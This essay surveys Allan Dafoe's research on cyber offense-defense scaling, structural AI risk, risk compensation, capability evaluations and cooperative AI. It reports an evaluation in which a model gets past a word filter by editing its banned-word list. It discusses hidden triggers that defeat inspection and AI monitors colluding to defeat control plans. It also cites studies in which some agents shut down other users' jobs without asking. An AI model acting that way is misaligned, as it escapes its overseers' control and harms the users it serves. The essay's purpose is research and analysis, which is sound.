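Cyber conflict is the case Dafoe has analysed most precisely. States already feel pressure to break into one another's networks before a crisis, and the pressure grows if attack becomes easier relative to defence. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) asked how that balance changes when both sides invest more.

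Suppose a piece of software has N undiscovered flaws. An attacker and a defender search independently, and each unit of effort finds one flaw. If the defender finds a flaw, it can patch it. If only the attacker finds it, the attacker has a "zero day", a flaw it can exploit without warning. For an attacker's effort A and a defender's effort D, neither larger than N, the expected number of zero days is:

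A × (N − D) / N

With ten flaws and equal effort on both sides, the results are:

| Effort by each side | Expected zero days |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 |

More investment helps the attacker up to the halfway point and the defender after that. When both sides put in little effort, they rarely find the same flaws, so the attacker keeps most of what it finds, but with enough effort the defender finds nearly all of them. Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in a model of ground invasion, where an army leaves gaps in its line until it is large enough to cover the whole front.

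AI that makes software flaws easier to find has the same effect as attackers and defenders both searching harder. It may therefore help attackers at first and defenders later, provided defenders can find most of the flaws faster than programmers add new ones. Defenders also benefit if different automated tools tend to find the same flaws.

The good outcome happens only if defenders use the tools available to them. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) makes this point about organisations that are slow to adopt new defences. If D is zero in the formula, the attacker can exploit every flaw it finds, no matter how good the tools available to everyone else are.

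*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) questions whether it is useful to work out which side the balance favours, since the goal is to push it towards defence either way. That is a fair objection to seeking a single verdict on cyberspace, but the scaling model is about when extra capability is dangerous, and it supports giving new tools to defenders first.

Shifting the balance towards defence may not always help, either. In *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, Dafoe and his coauthors model two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. The states do best when defence has a large advantage. They do worst when offence has a moderate one, because they pay for large arsenals to deter attack and fight large wars when deterrence fails. When offence has a very large advantage, wars are more frequent but smaller and quicker. In this model,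 a small shift towards defence from a very large offensive advantage could therefore leave both states worse off.

### How structure changes AI

In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Commentators first blamed its vision system. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, the car detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched that braking off. They feared that oversensitive braking would make the car look bad compared with its competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit.

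In late 2019, after the article appeared, American safety investigators named the safety driver, who was looking at her phone, as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor. By the one-agent test, this death looks like an ordinary accident, since an attentive driver would probably have prevented it. But the structural account better explains why the company had removed a safeguard and left so much to one bored person. It also suggests regulation and legal liability that bind every carmaker, which better engineers cannot supply.

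States have no regulator above them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe cite Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who knew that autonomous weapons could fail badly. He thought the United States would adopt them only if its adversaries did and gained an advantage by operating at machine speed. Dafoe's theory of military and economic competition predicts this kind of reluctant adoption.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a simplified race in which unsafe development was faster. They responded to what their opponent had just done, and those who had fallen behind chose the unsafe option more often. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, reach a more conditional result for states. In their model, if the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the state that is behind is not very capable, that state uses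 a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. The experiment shows that being behind can change people's choices, but a game played by volunteers is weak evidence about how a government or a large company would behave.

The number of competitors also matters. The Harris School of Public Policy describes a 2026 model by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn of firms racing to AGI. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports their finding that splitting the industry's resources among more firms shifts those resources towards speed. It also reports a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms keep racing for ever if the risk is low, but not if it is high. The firms find it harder to hold back when capabilities are hidden, presumably because neither can tell how far the other has got.

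### When safer technology invites more risk

Dafoe also worked with Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu and Eoghan Stafford on a model of the trade-off between safety and performance. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* introduces the model with a hypothetical puzzle. Researchers discover a cheap way to align many AI systems and tell every company about it, yet a few years later the systems on the market are as risky as before.

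People tend to take more risk when an activity becomes safer, which is called risk compensation. Drivers do this to some extent when they wear seatbelts. Competition makes the problem worse because a company can give up some of the added safety to get ahead of a rival.

A simplified contest with made-up figures shows how this works. Two identical labs each choose how far to push performance. A lab's chance of winning the market equals its share of their combined performance. Each unit of performance by either lab adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a disaster, which would destroy the prize and cost each lab four times the prize's value. Each lab keeps pushing until its expected loss from one more unit equals its expected gain. That happens at 50 units each, for a total risk of 10%. Suppose also that current technology limits each lab to 100 units.

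| Risk added per unit (percentage points) | Performance of each lab | Risk if both had stayed at 50 | Risk after both adjust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50 | 10% | 10% |
| 0.05 | 100 | 5% | 10% |
| 0.025 | 100 | 2.5% | 5% |

The first safety breakthrough halves the danger of each unit of performance, but the labs respond by doubling performance, so the public is no safer. The second breakthrough does reduce the risk, because the labs have reached the limit of what they can build. Modeling Cooperation draws the odd conclusion that small safety improvements may be most useful when companies are reckless, since reckless companies are already going as fast as they can.

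The exact cancellation depends on the form of this contest. Risk compensation usually removes only part of the benefit. It can raise the total risk above its original level, though Modeling Cooperation thinks this is highly unlikely in practice. The model also leaves out the possibility that safety research helps companies build more capable systems, which would move the limit.

By the same arithmetic, whether a risk counts as structural under the one-agent test depends partly on how many labs are competing. With five such labs, the total risk is 16%. If one quits in protest, the other four each push a little harder and the risk falls only to 15%. With two labs, the race would end if one quit. One company's restraint therefore reduces the risk far more in a small field than in a crowded one.

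There is little direct evidence that AI companies behave this way. *Notes on risk compensation* suggests that training on human feedback, by making models more reliable, may have made some labs comfortable releasing more capable ones. That is plausible, but the labs might have released them anyway.

### What tests of a single model can miss

Much of Dafoe's work at Google DeepMind concerns dangerous capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm. *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks* (2023), a paper led by Toby Shevlane and co-authored by Dafoe, argues for these evaluations and for tests of whether a model is inclined to use such capabilities harmfully. It also warns that testing will miss some risks because they depend too much on social, political and economic forces outside the model.

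In 2024 Dafoe and colleagues published test results for Gemini 1.0. In one test, the model had to write a message while a filter blanked out some of its words. It could succeed by noticing the problem, looking in a mock directory and editing the list of banned words. In another, it had two questions but only one web search, and had to use the search for the question about an event after its training data ended.

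On a five-point scale that Dafoe called very subjective, Gemini scored 3 for persuasion, 2 for the skills it would need to spread copies of itself, and between 1 and 2 for both cybersecurity and reasoning about its own situation. These scores are now out of date, as Dafoe expected. He said in the interview that he could imagine significant cyber capabilities within six to eighteen months.

A low score is reassuring only if the testers got the model to perform as well as it can. Dafoe noted that another team at Google had greatly improved language models' results on cyber tasks by giving them suitable tools and room to reason. He therefore wants companies to release models in stages and study what early users, such as security firms, do with them.

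Google's Frontier Safety Framework connects such tests to decisions. It sets "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a severe risk without extra protection, and describes how Google should respond when a model approaches one. When Dafoe gave the interview, the framework was six pages long and mostly a plan. The third version, from September 2025, added a level for harmful manipulation and dealt more fully with models that might resist correction or shutdown.

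Competition also affects the framework itself. In the second version, from February 2025, Google said that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Google was candid about this condition, which is an example of the problem that Zwetsloot and Dafoe described. A company's promise is weaker if the company may drop it when its rivals do not follow.

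Dafoe's own example of what testing misses is the railway. Nobody could have learned how railways would affect diplomacy in 1914 by inspecting the rails and a train, so "a railroad-level eval would not tell you this implication". An evaluation might show that a model can find submarines, but not how a frightened government would react to the news. Dafoe concludes that structural risks usually need a response from government, and an international one if they cross borders.

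Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), led by Rohin Shah and co-authored by Dafoe, sorts the same risks by what a developer can do about them, into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. It defines structural risk much as the 2019 test does, as harm from the interaction of several people, organisations or AI systems that changing one person or one system would not have prevented. The paper concentrates on misuse and misalignment, which is reasonable for a technical paper but leaves a large share of what worries Dafoe outside the company's main technical safety plan. It also separates structural risk from the other categories more neatly than Dafoe's own account does.

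### Disputes over the category

David Krueger, an AI researcher, thinks too few people have accepted the 2019 article's argument. Krueger (2023) argues in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* that most of the risk of extinction from AI is structural, like climate change. He thinks "accident" suggests that nobody could have foreseen the disaster, and "misuse" suggests someone who intends harm. He expects instead that somewhat selfish people will accept a small chance of catastrophe in return for a large personal benefit.

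Shah gave the best reply to this in the discussion below the essay, noting that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" can sound as if no particular person or organisation did wrong. Krueger agreed that this was a good point, but answered that talk of accidents makes people think developers only need to be more careful, when their incentives push them to be less careful. Steven Byrnes, another researcher, also defended "accident", arguing that newcomers tend to assume an AI catastrophe requires someone who wants one, so they need a word for catastrophes that nobody wants.

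Both sides are partly right, because intent and incentives can both contribute to the same harm. A chief executive who takes a reckless gamble under pressure from rivals is still responsible for it. The avalanche comparison obscures this responsibility because a slope, unlike an executive, makes no choices.

In *TASRA* (2023), Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell classify AI risks by accountability. They ask whose actions led to the harm, whether those people acted together and whether they acted deliberately. These questions form a decision tree that covers every case. The branch closest to structural risk is "diffusion of responsibility", where no single institution is mainly responsible for the technology. In their main story for this branch, companies automate their management to keep up with competitors, until the automated firms trade mostly with one another and people can no longer safely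 switch them off.

This scheme is better for identifying who should act, and Critch and Russell propose a body that would oversee how algorithms interact worldwide. But competition also contributes to harm in their other categories. They have a separate type for companies that are indifferent to the harm they cause, and a profitable firm that postpones safety work may belong there because of competition in its market. The Cuban missile crisis is a poor fit for diffusion of responsibility, since everyone knew which two men were responsible.

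Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, divides structural risks into three classes: those that begin with social structures, such as a race that leads a company to release an untested model; those that begin with AI systems, such as recommendation algorithms that alter politics; and feedback loops between the two. He concedes that the scheme is "somewhat of a chicken-and-egg problem", but argues that some loops are dangerous enough to deserve separate attention. That is a good reason to study loops, because a loop can often be broken at any point, but a weaker reason to sort risks by where they began. His definition of structural risk is also so wide that it covers almost any effect of AI on society, so it helps little in setting priorities.

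Sam Clarke, a GovAI researcher, had tried to prevent this kind of sprawl. In *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, he and Jess Whittlestone argued that structure is a perspective and not a list of risks, so it makes no sense to ask what proportion of AI risk is structural. One can still ask how much a given risk would fall if people's incentives changed. Clarke later wrote in a comment that the idea mostly adds an unnecessary and confusing abstraction. When something goes wrong, the cause can be malice, incompetence or incentives, and is often a mixture of all three.

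His plainer version describes structural risk almost as well, but it omits the one-agent test, which is the part of the 2019 article that can change a decision. If replacing one engineer or closing one laboratory would barely reduce a risk, money spent on better engineers or on persuading that laboratory will mostly be wasted, and the effort should go into rules that bind all the competitors. Where one agent's conduct would make a large difference, as in a race between two firms, persuasion may be worth more than a treaty. The test is rough, and people will disagree about the answers, but it gives them a quantity they can try to estimate, which the label "structural" alone does not.

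Rules that bind everyone are hard to establish. Zwetsloot and Dafoe write that such rules require a shared definition of the problem, agreement on what is allowed, technical means to monitor compliance, and political means to punish violations. They take some hope from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, which rivals agreed to because each stood to gain.

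## Cooperative AI: solving problems of cooperation

Rivals who would all gain from an agreement often fail to reach one, or reach it and then break it. Cooperative AI is research on AI that helps machines and people solve such problems. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) describes its aim as helping individuals, human or machine, "to find ways to improve their joint welfare". Dafoe, then at Oxford, wrote the paper with seven coauthors at DeepMind for a workshop at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

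AI's most famous successes at the time were in games such as chess and Go, where one player's gain is the other's loss, so the players have no reason to cooperate. In a rough keyword count, Dafoe and colleagues found that 10–15% of machine learning papers' citations to multi-agent research were to work on such games, compared with 2% for economics papers. Machine learning papers therefore focused more on conflict than economics papers did, though most of their citations were to other multi-agent research.

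In May 2021 Dafoe and five coauthors made the case for cooperative AI to a wider audience in a comment in *Nature*. In a passage reprinted in The Living Library's *Cooperative AI*, they wrote that self-driving cars were mastering the natural world but were still novices at coordinating with other cars and pedestrians. They blamed a "methodological individualism" in AI research. According to the University of Waterloo, where one coauthor works, they called for more research on cooperative games, norms and social tools, and for AI researchers to work with psychologists, lawyers and economists. GovAI's *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* credits the 2020 paper with the creation of the $15 million Cooperative AI Foundation.

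### Skill is different from niceness

Cooperative skill is the ability to find and secure agreements that benefit all parties to them, and even a ruthless negotiator may have a lot of it. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that today's models are nice, but that they mostly deal with one user at a time, so their niceness is little evidence of cooperative skill. Someone who sends an AI to negotiate will want it to represent them faithfully rather than be generous to the other side.

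Alignment is about the "vertical" relation between a person and the machine that works for them, while cooperative AI is mainly about "horizontal" relations between parties who each have a claim to be heard. Cooperative AI takes the parties' preferences as given, which keeps the subject precise but means that two AI systems helping criminals split their takings fairly would count as a success.

### Four capabilities

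Dafoe and colleagues divide the skill into four parts, each with its own technical problems.

- *Understanding* means predicting what others will do, often by working out what they want. Suppose one researcher would happily join a colleague on either of two projects, while the colleague cares about only one. If the first researcher doesn't know this, they may end up working apart. The technical problem is to infer preferences from behaviour when people can't fully state them and sometimes have reasons to hide them.
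- *Communication* is easy when interests coincide and hard when they conflict, because each side has a reason to mislead the other. One problem is how to share a single fact without exposing everything around it. Some forms of encryption already let researchers analyse patients' records without seeing them.
- *Commitment* means making promises and threats that others can believe. The hard part is building a device that enforces a promise with conditions attached. American states have tried this by law. Under the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, each member promises its electoral votes to the winner of the national vote, but only once enough other states have joined.
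- *Institutions* are the norms and rules that make the other three easier. Machine learning can search for better auctions or voting systems than people have designed. The difficulty is that nobody may be able to explain why the winning design works, and the losers of an election have to accept its result.

### A prisoner's dilemma, with and without a binding promise

Better information cannot replace commitment. In a hypothetical example, two states, North and South, have agreed to limit their weapons, and each can keep the agreement or cheat. The payoffs below, with North's first, come from Dafoe and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma.

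| | South keeps | South cheats |
|---|---|---|
| North keeps | 1, 1 | −0.5, 1.5 |
| North cheats | 1.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

If South keeps the agreement, North gets 1.5 by cheating and 1 by keeping it. If South cheats, North gets 0 by cheating and −0.5 by keeping it. North therefore gains 0.5 from cheating whatever South does, and South is in the same position. So both cheat and get 0, although both know they could have had 1 by keeping the agreement.

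Now suppose South can bind itself to keep the agreement if, and only if, North does. North can no longer get 1.5 by cheating. It gets 1 if it keeps the agreement and 0 if it cheats, so North keeps the agreement. South has a good reason to bind itself, because it ends up with 1 instead of 0. An unconditional promise would have been a mistake, because North would have cheated and left South with −0.5.

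The promise has to be binding. Otherwise, once North has kept its side, South would gain 0.5 by cheating, and North can foresee this. This is a commitment problem, in which all sides would gain from a deal but none can trust the others to keep it. South also has to be able to see what North did.

Repeated interaction can partly replace a contract. Suppose there is always a chance *p* of another round, and each state keeps the agreement until the other cheats. Keeping it forever is worth 1/(1 − *p*) on average, while cheating is worth 1.5 once and nothing afterwards. A state therefore does at least as well by keeping the agreement when *p* is at least one third. This works poorly in a race to AGI, because a competitor that expects to win outright expects no later round.

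### Two delegates in a box

People bargain slowly and hide what they want, because whatever they reveal can help the other side. Dafoe suggested to 80,000 Hours that each party could instead send an AI delegate into a sealed box. The delegates would speak freely inside, and the box would output only a proposed deal or a notice that they had not reached one.

In a made-up example, a seller will accept $60 or more and a buyer will pay up to $100. The delegates in the box compare these limits and split the difference, at $80, so the buyer and seller avoid a long round of bluffing. But a buyer who knows the rule can then calculate the seller's secret limit from the price. The box also can't stop the buyer from lying to the delegate at the start. By claiming a limit of $70, the buyer would have got the price down to $65. If the seller had lied too, and claimed to need $90, there would have been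 no deal.

The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that this problem is general. No procedure can guarantee every worthwhile sale when the buyer and seller each know only their own limit, can walk away and get no outside subsidy, and nobody can be sure in advance that a sale is worthwhile. The theorem applies to clever delegates too, but they could change its assumptions if they could prove to each other what their principals want. Dafoe mentions this kind of proof when he discusses a trusted AI mediator, and it seems more important than the box.

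### When both sides want to be fair

Honest agents who can make enforceable promises can still fail to cooperate if they disagree about what a fair deal is. Dafoe studied this problem with Julian Stastny, Maxime Riché and others in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021). The problem does not arise in the prisoner's dilemma, which has one obvious cooperative outcome, but many real situations have several, and the parties rank them differently.

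Suppose one deal gives North 6 and South 3, a second gives each of them 4, and failing to agree gives both nothing. An agent that wants the largest total will insist on the first deal, while one that wants equality will insist on the second. If each treats the other's proposal as cheating and punishes it, both get nothing.

Stastny and colleagues found that standard methods for training cooperative agents failed in games of this sort when the agents had learned different norms. Agents that could accept more than one norm cooperated much more. Greater skill therefore reduces the problem but does not remove it, because a rival can exploit a flexible agent by holding out for whichever norm suits the rival best.

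### Dafoe's case for investing early

Dafoe begins his argument for the programme by claiming that solving alignment is neither sufficient nor strictly necessary for a good outcome, and he admits that this is a strong claim.

Alignment alone is not enough to prevent conflict. If two hostile powers each have AI that does exactly what they intend, they can still go to war, with AI helping both sides. A good AI adviser could warn its leader against a ruinous war, which would help when leaders misjudge each other, but not when they understand each other perfectly and still can't trust a promise. Dafoe also cites the stock market "flash crash" of 2010, in which trading algorithms that made sense individually drove prices down together. The remedy was a rule that halts trading after a sudden fall, which suggests that good institutions can sometimes make up for unskilled agents.

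The claim that alignment is not necessary is weaker. Dafoe imagines that researchers have solved 90% of the problem, so that people can trust AI systems within known limits. A coordinated world could then agree to stay within those limits. But this assumes that people know the limits, and a system that hides its misalignment would mislead them about what those limits are. He adds that a coordinated world could appoint "a reasonable decision maker" to weigh the risks. In 2018 he had put robust totalitarianism first among his catastrophic risks, and a world that gives one authority such a decision has to make sure that it stays reasonable.

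Finally, Dafoe argued that early work on cooperative skill will be worthwhile. Wiblin objected that companies will build this skill anyway. Dafoe agreed that some of it will come by default but, as with safety research, he wants it to come sooner relative to AI's other abilities.

The argument is weakest where it moves from better agents to better relations among states. Governments often refuse inspections because they don't want to be inspected, and a skilled negotiator can't always change that. The case is stronger for tools that help people directly. Dafoe points to Google DeepMind's "Habermas Machine", a language model that reads people's views on a political question and drafts a statement they can all support. Participants preferred its drafts to those of human mediators, though endorsing a statement is much easier than keeping a treaty.

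### Will the skill arrive by itself?

The main rival view, which Dafoe calls the "super-cooperative AGI hypothesis", holds that as AI approaches AGI, it will become so good at cooperating that it can solve the world's coordination problems. If so, researchers can concentrate on alignment and leave the rest to AGI. Dafoe attributes the case for this view to Paul Christiano, who helped develop training on human feedback, and Carl Shulman, who studies the long-run effects of AI. In the version by Shulman that Dafoe finds most compelling, two rivals' AI systems build a third together. Each checks that the new system has no secret bias, and the rivals then let it decide for them.

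Dafoe has several doubts. People share a biology and much of their culture, and democracies can read each other's newspapers, but AI systems may have much stranger goals, such as a willingness to stake everything on a coin toss. A bargainer also has little reason to let an opponent inspect its inner workings. Even if it allowed an inspection, the inspector might never find a hidden trigger that could reverse its behaviour. Wiblin pointed out, however, that anyone can test a copy of a model thousands of times before trusting it, which nobody can do with a diplomat.

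Much of this dispute depends on whether one AI system can verify another. Shulman's story requires such verification, which Dafoe's hidden trigger defeats. Verification is already a central aim of alignment research, so progress there would also help with cooperation. Alignment and cooperative AI therefore overlap more than the contrast between vertical and horizontal suggests.

In a 2021 exchange with Critch, Christiano wrote that coordination among reasonably aligned AI systems would be very similar to coordination among humans. He thought that helping existing people and institutions to coordinate was generally more valuable than technical work such as multi-agent reinforcement learning. He also expected that aligning individual systems well would resolve most of the failures Critch had described. Dafoe is right that Christiano sees less need for a separate technical programme, but Christiano's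 reason in that exchange was not that AGI would be super-cooperative.

Another group would prefer AI that is very good at materials science but bad at dealing with people, because it would be less able to outwit anyone. Dafoe associates this view with Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, though he said that he couldn't speak for them. Yudkowsky has described a design like this, which he called a "behaviorist genie", in which the AI's makers stop it from modelling minds in any detail. In his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, he also warned that sufficiently intelligent systems would probably cooperate well enough to act as a single agent, and would leave humanity out. He shares the forecast that Dafoe attributes to Christiano and Shulman, but is much more pessimistic about what it implies.

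Dafoe answers that rapid technical progress will cause disruption that people can't manage without better cooperation. The alternative, an AI that is excellent at science but naive about people, also looks less likely now. Companies train general models on an enormous range of human writing, and these models learn social skills along with chemistry. Avoiding that would take a deliberate effort that no leading company seems to be making.

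### How it could backfire

Dafoe and colleagues concede that more cooperation within a group can hurt people outside it. Criminals cooperate, and so do companies that fix prices. Pricing algorithms may learn to keep prices high without exchanging messages. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that humans could become the outsiders if AI systems can deal with one another much more easily than with us.

Collusion between AI systems is also a safety problem. Many plans for controlling advanced AI rely on some systems to monitor others, and they fail if those systems collude. Dafoe thinks this is probably one of the biggest safety drawbacks of cooperative AI, and wants researchers to study it early.

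The same abilities also make threats more effective. Understanding people helps an agent find their weak points, and a device that makes promises believable can also make blackmail threats believable. The 2020 paper nevertheless hypothesizes that large, widely shared gains in cooperative skill usually do more good than harm. It argues that gains in coercion tend to cancel out, as when two chess players both improve, while gains in cooperation add up. It also notes that larger cooperative groups have tended to outcompete smaller parasitic ones, from cells to states.

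The cancelling argument is the weakest part. The paper supports it by observing that nuclear weapons have not made the world more destructive, because leaders who have them became more careful. In the later interview, Dafoe said that nuclear brinkmanship had arguably caused more expected harm than the world wars. That judgement counts the disasters that could have happened, which is the right way to assess a threat. By that measure, two sides that become equally good at threatening each other can both be much worse off. It would be safer to favour tools that need everyone's consent, such as contracts, as the paper itself suggests.

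### How groups of AI agents behave

Companies now run AI agents in large groups, so researchers can test some of these claims. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a 2025 report for the Cooperative AI Foundation led by Lewis Hammond, sorts the failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Miscoordination can occur even when all the agents have the same goal.

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied agents with a shared goal. They asked either a single agent or a team of one manager and eight programmers to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. They told the agents to catch at least 95% of cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Meeting both targets was impossible, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

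Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models in the study, caught a 59-percentage-point smaller share of cases when working in teams than when working alone. For two weaker models, the gap was only one and five points. In a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, while the others lost between 12 and 17. If cooperation simply improved with general ability, more capable models should have had smaller gaps in both tasks.

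In the sepsis task, much of the trouble came from diffusion of responsibility. Team members tested the finished system less often, and when they noticed harm, they were more likely to treat it as someone else's job. Differences in testing, noticing and fixing accounted statistically for 84% of the gap, though this explanation worked less well for the news task. Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. Putting one agent in charge of safety and having the manager write down the safety requirements helped most reliably.

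Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, came closer to Dafoe's horizontal problem by giving each agent a different user. They ran 77 scenarios with up to five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba, and compared separate agents with one coordinator that served everybody. These are the results for Claude Opus 5 when the separate agents could talk to each other:

| Task and measure | One coordinator | Separate agents |
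|---|---|---|
| Sharing a computing budget (share of the best possible value) | 64% | 30% |
| Merging code before a deadline (share of the best feasible value) | 92% | 81% |
| Booking urgent patients (booked in time, and the displaced patient rebooked) | 84.3% | 70.5% |

In the budget task, many agents in large teams never acted. OpenAI's and Alibaba's models shut down or shrank other users' jobs without asking, about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. In a fourth task, agents arranged group meals and trips, and one user made a special request. The request nearly always reached the agent that placed the order, but that agent often paid without having read it.

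The coordinator has an advantage because it sees every request at once, but separate agents can still beat it. When Paliskara and colleagues told the clinic's agents not to put off urgent patients and to act on whatever they heard, Opus 5's success rate rose to 95.3%. In the ordering task, a check that blocked payment until the agent had read its messages fixed 73% of failed runs, compared with 46% for retrying alone.

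The models in these experiments did not cooperate well without help, which supports Dafoe. But a few sentences of instruction or a simple rule were often enough, so the models already had much of the ability and lacked the right procedure. This favours work on institutions over making individual agents more skilled. The results carry over less well to international politics, because the experimenters could appoint a leader or impose a rule, and nobody has that authority over two hostile states.
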